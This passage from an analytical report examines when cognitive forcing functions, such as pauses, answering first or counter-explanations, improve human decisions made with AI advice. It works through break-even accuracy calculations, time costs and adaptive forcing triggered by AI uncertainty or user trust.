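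### Recalculating the 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues reported how often people found the right ingredient in all meals and in the meals where the AI was wrong. Accuracy in the other meals follows from these figures, because the advice was right for 75% of meals. With explanations alone, accuracy was 56% overall and 8% with wrong advice. If *x* is accuracy with right advice, then

0.75 × *x* + 0.25 × 8% = 56%

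so *x* is 72%. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. Forcing therefore cost about 5 percentage points when the advice was right and gained 19 when it was wrong.

If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, forcing would stop helping at the accuracy *p* where the losses equal the gains:

*p* × 5 = (1 − *p*) × 19

This gives a break-even accuracy of 19 ÷ 24, or about 79%. If the AI system were more accurate than that, the same forcing functions would lower people's overall accuracy.

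| AI's accuracy | People's accuracy with explanations | People's accuracy with forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 46% | 51% | +5 points |
| **75% (the experiment)** | 56% | 57% | +1 point |
| **90%** | 66% | 63% | −3 points |
| **95%** | 69% | 65% | −4 points |

This calculation is approximate because it uses rounded averages that the researchers had adjusted statistically. Rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 75% to 84%, and chance adds much more uncertainty. The loss in accuracy when the advice is right may be zero, in which case forcing would never lower accuracy. People would also probably treat a 95% accurate system differently from a 75% accurate one.

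The result also depends on how success is measured. When success also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, forcing lowered the success rate by about 5 points when the AI's advice was right and raised it by only 6 points when the advice was wrong. By this measure, forcing breaks even when the AI is about 56% accurate, so it was already slightly harmful at the 75% accuracy used in the experiment.

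Even so, people with forcing seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong. They chose the AI's ingredient in about 67% of meals when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, compared with 72% and 64% for people with explanations alone. These figures give a *d′*, a measure of discrimination, of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. Their threshold for accepting advice was also stricter, which explains why they gained almost nothing overall despite judging advice better. Most of the advice was right, so even a small increase in wrongly rejected advice cancelled much of the benefit.

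Most of the interfaces didn't record a first answer, so these figures can't show how often the advice changed someone's mind. Forcing might simply have led people to ignore the AI on some meals and answer alone. The group without AI provides a rough check. By the same calculation, this group was right on about 40% of the meals for which others got right advice and on 49% of those for which others got wrong advice. If people had ignored the AI at random, they would have had to do so on nearly half the meals to raise their accuracy with wrong advice from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy with right advice would then have fallen to about 57%, but it fell only to 67%. So they probably ignored the AI more often when it was wrong.

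### Comparing other experiments

The same calculation can separate sensitivity from response bias in other experiments that reported how people treated both right and wrong advice.

| Experiment and change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buçinca and colleagues: forcing instead of explanations alone** | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| **Bo and colleagues: conclusion removed, logic questions** | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.3 → 0.5 |
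| **Bo and colleagues: conclusion removed, jar questions** | 91% → 67% | 85% → 57% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| **Bo and colleagues: reminder to verify, logic questions** | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| **Shaw and Nave: payment and feedback** | 88% → 92% | 80% → 58% | 0.3 → 1.2 |

These values of *d′* come from group averages and have no margins of error, so small differences mean little. The experiments also counted acceptance differently. Bo and colleagues' figures, for example, cover only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. The table is therefore better for comparing conditions within an experiment than across experiments.

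In the jar task, removing the conclusion cut overreliance by 28 percentage points, the largest fall in the table, but people were no better at telling good advice from bad. The same change may have improved discrimination on logic questions. The clearest improvement in discrimination came from Shaw and Nave's payment and feedback, which aren't forcing functions.

The assumptions questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested led to the lowest rates of both errors, as expected if they improved discrimination, but they were not significantly better than asking no questions.

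*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a 10-second pause after the advice appeared, only for people who had just reported high trust in the AI. The pause reduced the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates and raised accuracy. This shows that the pause helped, but not that people judged advice better. The sum of Tom's two rates also fell, from 80 to 70 percentage points, though his sensitivity stayed the same. People with very high trust may accept too much advice, and a stricter threshold alone can raise their accuracy.

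Designers can also shift response bias toward more reliance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. People who also saw separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications followed more of the right advice than those who didn't (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). People became more willing to follow the AI when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had made its advice equally accurate when the assessments disagreed.

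*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. An experiment that measured only how people responded to correct advice would have shown an improvement.

Knowing the subject may not be enough to judge advice well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. A team's skill at answering didn't predict its skill at using the AI. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

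### When the AI is usually right

The break-even calculation applies to any forcing function. If forcing gains *G* percentage points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and loses *L* when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only while the AI's accuracy is below

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If an AI system is right 80% of the time, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy only if people gain more than 4 percentage points of accuracy when the advice is wrong for every point they lose when it is right. If the system is right 98% of the time, they have to gain more than 49 points for every point lost.

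AI systems are already above the roughly 79% break-even point on some difficult tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study in *Science* that tested the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If forcing affected doctors exactly as it affected the people who judged meals, it would slightly lower their accuracy with advice from this system. The effects are unlikely to be identical, but doctors who are much less accurate than an AI system could lose a lot of accuracy by rejecting its advice.

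Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some are often worse than others. If mistakes after wrong advice did three times as much damage as mistakes after right advice, the break-even point from the meal experiment would rise from 79% to about 92%. A hospital might reasonably accept more mistakes in total if forcing prevented the most dangerous ones.

Underreliance can also be the larger problem. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. It contradicted people's own judgement in about a third of cases, and they then adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Per 100 cases, people missed about 14 right answers by keeping their own answer and lost fewer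 than three by switching to a wrong one. Making people more sceptical of the AI could have prevented only the mistakes caused by switching, and might have led them to reject more right answers.

Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little and discriminated too poorly. In their solution, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides the cases on which they disagree, so no one has to judge advice. In a simulation using the recorded answers, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. Yet when the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it in 53% of disagreements, far more often than people who received advice gave way to it. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, and the second person sided with it in 71% of the disagreements where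 it was. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

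## Time and workload costs

Like having a second person settle disagreements with the AI, every forcing function takes paid time because it adds a step. If an insurance clerk must answer a question about each AI suggestion, she may spend 15 more seconds on the claim, think harder, lose her place in the policy and find the screen confusing. These burdens don't always increase together. A well-aimed question may take only a few seconds to answer but require a lot of thought, unlike a blank 30-second wait, which requires none.

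### How researchers measure the costs

Added time is the easiest burden to measure. Software records when a case opens and when the person decides, and researchers compare the time taken by people with and without the forcing function. But the recorded time includes any breaks. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, stopped counting when a clinician hadn't touched the keyboard or mouse for 60 seconds. That rule excludes breaks but could also exclude careful reading.

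Researchers mostly measure mental effort by asking people to rate it. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Kashiouris and colleagues used a short version with only mental demand, time pressure and effort. Another method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. This method doesn't rely on self-ratings, but responding to the tones is extra work and may change how people treat the advice.

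Researchers can measure interruption by counting the prompts and timing how long people take to resume their task. Perceived complexity is an opinion about the interface, so a rating is enough to measure it. Perceived complexity can differ from effort. In the 2021 meal experiment, people rated cognitive forcing functions as more complex but not more difficult.

Forcing functions are meant to make people think, so a higher effort score isn't necessarily bad. The questions about AI plans that Ghosh and colleagues tested didn't significantly raise cognitive load, but that may be because the questions were easy or because some people barely considered them.

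### Accuracy and speed under time pressure

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues measured both time and accuracy in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. Two medicines were correct, but the one that matched more symptoms earned full credit and the other earned half. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Following a second-best or wrong recommendation counted as overreliance.

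In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien. The countdown turned red at zero, but they could continue.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers, no AI** | 66% | 86 | – |
| **No timers, advice shown at once** | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| **No timers, own answer first** | 79% | 79 | 36% |
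| **Timers, no AI** | 51% | 44 | – |
| **Timers, advice shown at once** | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| **Timers, own answer first** | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, giving an answer first made no significant difference to time, accuracy or overreliance. With timers, it significantly reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per alien, and the small gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

At those speeds, someone who sees the advice immediately treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, earning about 22 points and losing eight. Someone who answers first treats about 22 aliens, earning 17 points and losing five. The better design depends on what happens to the aliens still waiting. An emergency department with a long queue might prefer the faster design, while an office that finishes all its cases each day might prefer the one with fewer mistakes.

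In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Answering before seeing the AI's advice took 17 seconds longer in both kinds of block. But people who had worked with timers kept working fast without them, so the untimed blocks didn't show how people behave when unhurried. For that reason, each person in the larger experiment did only one kind of session.

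Swaroop and colleagues also divided people into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. Most people stayed in the same group from the first half of the session to the second, and those who overrelied more tended to answer faster. Only the group that overrelied less was more accurate than both the AI and people without AI.

The two groups also responded differently to the designs. Some participants got a random mix of no advice, immediate advice and advice after their own answer. When these participants had timers, the overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with immediate advice and 70% when they answered first, though answering first took longer. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. People who overrelied less were about as accurate with either design on hard puzzles, and faster with immediate advice. The extra time therefore seems to have helped mainly people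 who would otherwise have copied the AI on difficult cases. This analysis was exploratory, though, and each group probably had only about two dozen people.

### What eye doctors said about slower designs

*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard et al., 2023) studied ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, who screen diabetes patients for damage to the retina. The patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctor has an hour to finish each screening. An AI system marks two signs of damage and labels each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

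Doctors usually spent about 15 seconds on an image, but only about five when the AI had labelled all of a patient's images green. With ten images per patient, that saves about 100 seconds, but it also gives doctors less chance to notice what the AI missed. One doctor recalled a large tumour in an image that the system had labelled green because it doesn't look for tumours.

The researchers built a prototype that hid the AI's findings until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. Doctors who found an abnormality also had to write a reason. If the AI had found an abnormality and the doctor had not, the prototype then showed the AI's finding so that the doctor could reconsider. Six ophthalmologists saw a demonstration and gave their opinions.

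Three of the doctors thought the designs would improve accuracy but slow them down. One of them called the prototype the best way to work if she had "all the time in the world". The other three couldn't imagine the designs making their diagnoses more accurate. One said of having to write reasons, "from an efficiency point of view—no thanks". Doctors already record their findings in the patient's file, so the extra text seemed repetitive.

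Hiding the labels worried the doctors who used them most. One explained that if she trusts the AI and sees its answer first, she can take a shortcut through the images, but if the answer comes afterwards, she has to analyse every image as new. The design is meant to make her do this analysis, and the time she would lose is time she had saved by looking less carefully. Doctors who already ignored the labels, or looked at them only after examining the originals, didn't mind having them hidden.

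Four of the six doctors found the feature that showed them an AI finding they had missed most helpful. It interrupts doctors only when they and the AI disagree. Some doctors still disliked the idea of the AI checking their work, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

These are opinions about a prototype that nobody used with patients, so they don't show how much time it would take. Doctors may overestimate the delay. Bach and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists took about as long when they gave a provisional diagnosis first as when they saw the AI's answer immediately. But a hospital would still have to persuade doctors who expect it to slow them down.

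### Minutes per additional correct decision

If a company makes people wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice on each of 200 cases, the waits add up to 100 minutes. The company can estimate the effect on accuracy from the 2021 meal experiment, in which cognitive forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right.

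| | AI wrong 25% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases with wrong advice** | 50 | 10 |
| **Right decisions gained on those cases** | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| **Right decisions lost on the other cases** | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| **Overall change in right decisions** | +2 | −7.6 |
| **Minutes per additional right decision** | 50 | None gained |
| **Minutes per additional right decision if nothing is lost on right advice** | 11 | 53 |

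This is only an illustration, because the gain and loss come from all three forcing designs together, and the wait alone may have done better or worse. The 50-minute figure is also very sensitive to chance because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

With the more accurate AI, whose accuracy is well above the break-even point of about 79%, the company would spend 100 minutes and make about eight fewer right decisions. The last row shows the most favourable case, in which the loss when the AI's advice was right was due to chance. Even then, each additional right decision takes five times as long with the more accurate AI, because people wait just as often but the AI makes only a fifth as many errors.

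The wait would add less time if people used it for work they would have done anyway. Someone who would have studied each case for ten seconds before looking at the advice loses only 20 seconds per case, which lowers the total from 50 minutes to 33.

Whether 50 minutes is too long depends on the mistake. *Counting the Bandages* proposes a "break-even defect cost", the number of minutes lost to an error at which a faster but less accurate way of working stops being worthwhile. Here the wait is worthwhile if a wrong decision takes more than 50 minutes to put right. A wrongly refused insurance claim that leads to an appeal could easily take longer, but a poor choice of ingredient wouldn't.

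### When checking uses up the time AI saves

People who check AI output carefully spend time on it even without a forcing function. *Counting the Bandages* divides the time a task takes with AI into giving instructions (*P*), waiting for the output (*L*), checking it (*V*) and, on average, repairing its mistakes (*R*). If *H* is the time the task takes without AI, then AI saves time only when

*P* + *L* + *V* + *R* < *H*

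A better AI system reduces repairs, but the time spent requesting, waiting for and checking its output still limits how much time it saves. If those three steps take 15 minutes for a report that takes an hour to write without AI, AI can make the work at most four times as fast. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, expert review time alone limited GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup.

A worker can always save more time by not checking the AI's output. In the paper's hypothetical example, two analysts receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to produce by hand. One finishes in 34 minutes after finding and fixing two wrong figures, and the other finishes in six minutes and leaves them in. A comparison of time alone would favour the second analyst.

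AI drafts can save only a little time on short texts, which are already quick to write. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used an AI draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they started to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. They then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for the others. The extra reading offset the time saved on writing, and total time didn't differ significantly.

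Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found a similar pattern in a small randomised trial. Seventeen physicians wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from a template or by correcting an AI draft. From a template, a summary took about seven minutes and a referral about three. Correcting an AI draft took about a minute less for summaries and about a minute more for referrals, though neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians always wrote the referral second, when they already knew the case, so an AI draft could save them less work. Experts rated the corrected drafts higher than the template-based documents on most measures of quality, so correcting them may have been worthwhile even where it saved no time.

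Some clinicians save time with AI even after checking its output. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found that a physician in an orthopaedic office spent 81 seconds per visit on documentation without AI and 55 seconds when editing an AI note. A 30-second wait before each note would outweigh that 26-second saving unless the physician could do other work during the wait. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included editing time and found that AI reduced documentation time overall. But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that some small studies with less favourable results may be missing.

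Checking can also feel easier without being faster. In the study by Kashiouris and colleagues, which covered 14 emergency departments, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters when AI drafted a note but spent about as long editing it as editing their own notes. The editing time didn't include writing the first draft, so they may still have saved time overall. Workload scores fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey before the AI was introduced and 15 afterwards. Those who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply.

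The best-known measurement for programmers comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Screen recordings of some tasks showed that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output and 4% waiting for it. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and correcting. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108, so checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

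Later tools probably save developers time. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI in a follow-up that began in August 2025, though the estimate ranges from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the true saving may be larger.

In a survey for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of developers thought they spent less time overall on six kinds of development work, even as their work shifted towards verification. Such impressions can be wrong, as they were in METR's first study, where developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. To find out whether a forcing function uses up all the time AI saves, a company should therefore time the whole task, including corrections after approval, rather than rely on its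 staff's estimates.

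## Forcing applied only to selected cases

Adaptive forcing applies a forcing function only to some cases or users, chosen by a signal such as the AI's confidence or the user's trust. For example, an insurance company could impose a 30-second wait only on claims where the AI's advice is likely to be wrong. Compared with a wait on every claim, this would save most of the waiting time and give clerks fewer occasions to talk themselves out of good advice. People also see fewer prompts, so they may be less likely to start ignoring them.

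### When forcing a case is worthwhile

Let *q* be the probability that the advice on a case is wrong. As in the break-even calculation, *G* is how much forcing raises the chance of a right decision when the advice is wrong, and *L* is how much it lowers that chance when the advice is right. Let *s* be the cost of a wrong decision and *t* the cost of the extra time. Forcing is worthwhile when

*q* × *G* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *L* × *s* + *t*

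Suppose a wrong decision takes an hour to correct, the wait lasts half a minute, and forcing has the effects estimated from the 2021 meal experiment (a gain of 19 percentage points and a loss of 5). The clerk has one unusual claim and one routine claim.

| | Unusual claim | Routine claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the advice is wrong** | 40% | 5% |
| **Expected gain from forcing** | 0.40 × 0.19 × 60 = 4.6 minutes | 0.05 × 0.19 × 60 = 0.6 minutes |
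| **Expected loss from forcing** | 0.60 × 0.05 × 60 = 1.8 minutes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.9 minutes |
| **Extra time** | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| **Worth forcing?** | Yes | No |

With these numbers, forcing is worthwhile when the advice has more than about a 24% chance of being wrong. If the wait took no time, the threshold would still be about 21%, which is equivalent to the break-even accuracy of 79%.

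The gain can also vary from case to case. Claims that confuse the AI may confuse the clerk too, and making her wait doesn't help if she can't find the mistake, even when the AI is likely to be wrong.

### Uncertainty and confident errors

The obvious trigger is the AI's own uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure it with entropy. If a model gives one of two answers the probability *p*, then

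*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy *H* is 0 when the model assigns a probability of 100% to one answer and 1 when it assigns 50% to each of the two answers. A designer picks a threshold and flags every case with entropy above it. A 24% chance of error corresponds to an entropy of about 0.8.

This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and so on. If the model is 95% sure of a wrong answer, that case won't be selected for forcing. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 claims and the company applies forcing to the 20 claims with the highest uncertainty. The table compares an uncertainty signal that catches most of the errors with one that misses most of them.

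| | Signal catches 7 errors | Signal catches 3 errors | Forcing on all 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right decisions gained** | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.90 |
| **Right decisions lost** | 0.65 | 0.85 | 4.50 |
| **Overall change** | +0.68 | −0.28 | −2.60 |
| **Errors with no forcing** | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| **Waiting time** | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |

Both signals do less damage than forcing everything, but only the better one improves decisions.

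Forcing also makes little sense when the signal is good enough to act on directly. If there are only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim, and the signal shows that the advice is more likely wrong than right, the software could recommend the other answer. In the example, forcing is therefore useful only when the chance of error is between 24% and 50%. With more than two answers, knowing that one is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, but the company could still hide the advice or send the claim to a colleague. Forcing is most useful with a signal that is informative but unreliable, and such a signal will miss some errors.

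Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a case. One of their designs used these estimates to decide whether to show the AI's recommendation. It worked better when the AI's confidence matched its correctness than when that confidence was misleading. In cases where the person was more likely than the AI to be right, this design improved decisions if the AI was wrong but worsened them if the AI was right, compared with always showing the recommendation.

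Model uncertainty is also higher for some groups of people than for others. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of loan applicants whose groups have thin or incomplete credit records. A model may be well calibrated for applicants overall but not for these groups, and a single threshold would then flag them more often. The flag is meant to make the lender examine the prediction more closely, but a lender may count it against the applicant and refuse a loan that the model would have granted. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions by Angelova and colleagues, which found that most judges' overrides of an algorithm were no better than random.

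Sargeant and colleagues prefer flagging an uncertain prediction to hiding it, at least under British discrimination law. Hiding uncertain predictions sends some groups into a separate, often slower process at higher rates than others, which a company would find harder to justify than flagging. Their argument is legal, and they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions in practice.

### Stakes and skill

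Higher stakes do little to strengthen the case for forcing, because they multiply both the gain and the loss in the inequality. If a wrong decision took ten hours to fix instead of one, the threshold would fall only from 24% to 21%. A company that applied forcing to all its most expensive claims would still lose correct decisions if the AI were 95% accurate on them.

Stakes matter much more if forcing never leads people to reject good advice, because the only drawback is then the time it takes. The threshold is then about 4% when a mistake wastes an hour and 0.4% when it wastes ten. Stakes also matter when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, as it can in medicine.

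A user's skill matters because someone who can't do the task gains little from being made to think about it. But skill is hard to measure quickly. In the extra-click experiment, Collins and colleagues judged each person's skill in a subject from five questions. Someone who gets half of such questions right on average has about a 19% chance of getting four or five right, which would make them appear better than a model that is 60% accurate. A longer quiz would reduce these mistakes but take more of the time that selective forcing is meant to save.

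### Trust as the trigger

Srinivasan and Thomason selected cases using people's trust in the AI, which can change from one case to the next. Each participant worked through 30 cases. For each case, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

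Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. When the AI contradicted them, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what the AI did when trust fell below 5 or rose above 8.

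| What people got | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons why the AI's answer might be right** | Trust below 5 | Less underreliance and better decisions |
| **Reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong** | Trust above 8 | Less overreliance and better decisions |
| **Reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong** | Always | Less benefit than when shown only at high trust |
| **10-second pause before the final decision** | Trust above 8 | Less overreliance and better decisions |
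| **"AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice** | Trust below 5 | No clear benefit |

Counter-explanations, which are reasons against the AI's answer, provide the best evidence here for selective forcing, because Srinivasan and Thomason compared showing them always with showing them only when users' trust was high. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The researchers suggest that people stop examining counter-explanations they see every time.

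The evidence for selective pauses is weaker. No group had to pause on every case, so the experiment can't show that pausing only at high-trust moments was better than pausing every time. The experiment tested the pause only on science questions, with about 30 people in each group. Everyone also had to give a first answer after waiting at least ten seconds, so even the comparison group had done some forced thinking.

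Comparing only the high-trust moments can bias the results, because a pause or a counter-explanation can change how much people trust the AI later. The people who report high trust in one group may therefore differ from those who report it in another.

The approach also worked with a real language model. Sixty people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Half of them got supporting reasons when their trust in it was low and counter-explanations when their trust was high. In this group, overreliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56% in the other group, and underreliance at low trust was 44%, compared with 65%.

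A product would need to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways to estimate trust from the interaction, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. An F1 score is 1 when a method has no misses or false alarms, and low when it has many of either.

The software could ask the clerk to rate her trust in the AI. Having to give these ratings didn't noticeably change how people behaved in the experiment (overreliance was 35% with the ratings and 37% without). But a rating after every claim adds a step to the clerk's work, and participants knew whether the AI had just been right, while she may not find out for months, if ever.

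If the AI is far more accurate than the clerk, a trust rating of 9 may be about right, and making her pause could lead to more bad decisions than it prevents. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's reliability instead of using a fixed cut-off.

### Finding the people who overrely

Another option is to identify people who often follow wrong advice and treat them differently. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) reused the puzzles about sick aliens from their study of time pressure. They had the AI give wrong advice on a few easy puzzles, called probes, and recorded who followed it. Answers to two probes were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half of participants who overrelied more. Adding response times and personality questionnaires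 didn't improve the accuracy.

In a larger experiment, the researchers gave 526 people two probes and then changed the kind of help they got. For people who overrelied more, the adapted design showed the advice immediately when the AI was right or partly right and hid it when the AI was wrong. People who overrelied less had to answer first on easy puzzles where the AI was right or partly right, and saw the advice immediately on all other puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy was above or below the AI's.

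| | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design adapted to their group** | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| **Design meant for the other group** | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| **Advice always shown immediately** | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| **Random mix of designs** | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Adapting the design significantly helped people who overrelied more, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of the others or to accuracy overall. The others also took longer, at 51 seconds per puzzle compared with 44 when they always saw the advice immediately.

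Swaroop and colleagues' results are weak evidence for adaptive forcing, because the people who benefited were never shown the wrong advice, rather than being forced to think about it. The researchers also treated the AI as uncertain when it was wrong, which is information no product would have. Sorting people by how much they overrelied added little. When wrong advice was hidden, people who overrelied more scored 3 points above the AI and the others scored 8 points above it, so giving everyone that design would have done at least as well as adapting to each group.

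The probes may be more useful than the adapted design. A company could use them to find out which clerks need a different interface or more training. But it would have to keep the planted advice from affecting real customers, and Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors, for example, will know if a patient is fake. Clerks might also reasonably worry about what else a manager would do with a record of who followed the planted advice.

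### Learning which kind of help to give

Designers can have software learn the rules from records of how people did with different kinds of help, instead of writing the rules themselves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the best results. "Offline" means that it learns from data collected beforehand rather than by experimenting on new users.

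The researchers first gave 142 people a varying mix of four kinds of help: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation shown only on request. They sorted each decision into one of 64 situations, defined by the person's Need for Cognition, what they seemed to know, the fact that settled the case (such as a medical condition), and whether the AI was right. When the goal was immediate accuracy, the software in effect looked up which kind of help had led to the most right answers in each situation. The 256 combinations of situation and help had an average of about 13 decisions each, from a total of about 3,400, so some of the software's choices must have rested on little evidence.

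The learned rules worked well on new people. In an experiment with 316 people, those who got help according to the rules were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In another with 964 people, they were also more accurate than those who always got explanations alone and those who got random help. Some groups were more accurate than the AI. In the smaller experiment, people high in Need for Cognition got 75% right with the learned rules, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone.

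As in the alien experiment, however, the software had a signal indicating whether each AI recommendation was correct. The rules mostly showed the recommendation when it was right and hid it when it was wrong. Because there were only two sets of exercises to choose from, the software could have been right every time by recommending the other set whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the signal isn't realistic and say they used it to keep the experiment simple. Their results show what adaptive help can achieve with a perfect signal, but not how much of the benefit would remain with a real model's confidence scores.

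For people low in Need for Cognition, the rules sometimes offered wrong advice on request instead of hiding it. This is probably because these people opened optional advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait, so offering advice on request was almost the same as hiding it. The researchers also trained rules to help people learn the task, but those had less consistent effects.

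### Whether an unforced case looks safe

If the software makes the clerk stop only at doubtful claims, she may conclude that the others are fine. Whether she is right depends on how good the signal is, which she can't tell from the screen. In the example where the signal caught seven of the ten errors, the advice was wrong on three of the other 80 claims (about 4%), compared with 10% of all claims. With the signal that caught three, it was wrong on seven of the 80 (about 9%), so the claims where she didn't have to stop were hardly safer than average.

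One result from the alien puzzles suggests that people become less careful when they never see completely wrong advice. Among people who overrelied less, those who never saw such advice followed 61% of the partly right advice, compared with 51% for those who had the design adapted to their group. They also worked faster and found the AI more helpful. Being less careful did them little harm because the researchers had removed all the completely wrong advice. With a real signal, some of that advice would still reach people who had become less careful.

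In other experiments, however, Collins and colleagues' extra click and Rastogi and colleagues' extra time for doubtful cases also made people use the AI's advice less on other cases. Ma and colleagues found that hiding some recommendations could lead to worse decisions than showing all of them with the AI's confidence. They suspect that people had got used to working without the AI.

People's conclusions probably depend on what they have seen of the AI. In the alien puzzles, the advice that remained was good. In the extra-click experiment, a message had told people that the model was worse than they were at another subject. A cleaner test would use forcing on doubtful cases for only one of two groups. Both groups would then see the same confident error from the AI, without forcing, and researchers would compare how many people in each group caught it.

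Until someone runs that test, a company could force a small random share of the unflagged claims and tell its clerks that it does so. Clerks could then no longer assume that the software had found nothing to worry about in an unforced claim. If a second person also checked the randomly chosen claims, the company would learn how many confident errors its signal was missing.

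## Whether the effects last with repeated use

People often claim that the benefits of forcing functions shrink as the novelty fades. An insurance clerk who has to answer a question about the AI's advice may think hard about the question on her first day and barely read it by her hundredth claim. But she might also learn to use the question well, which would increase the benefit.

### How to measure the change

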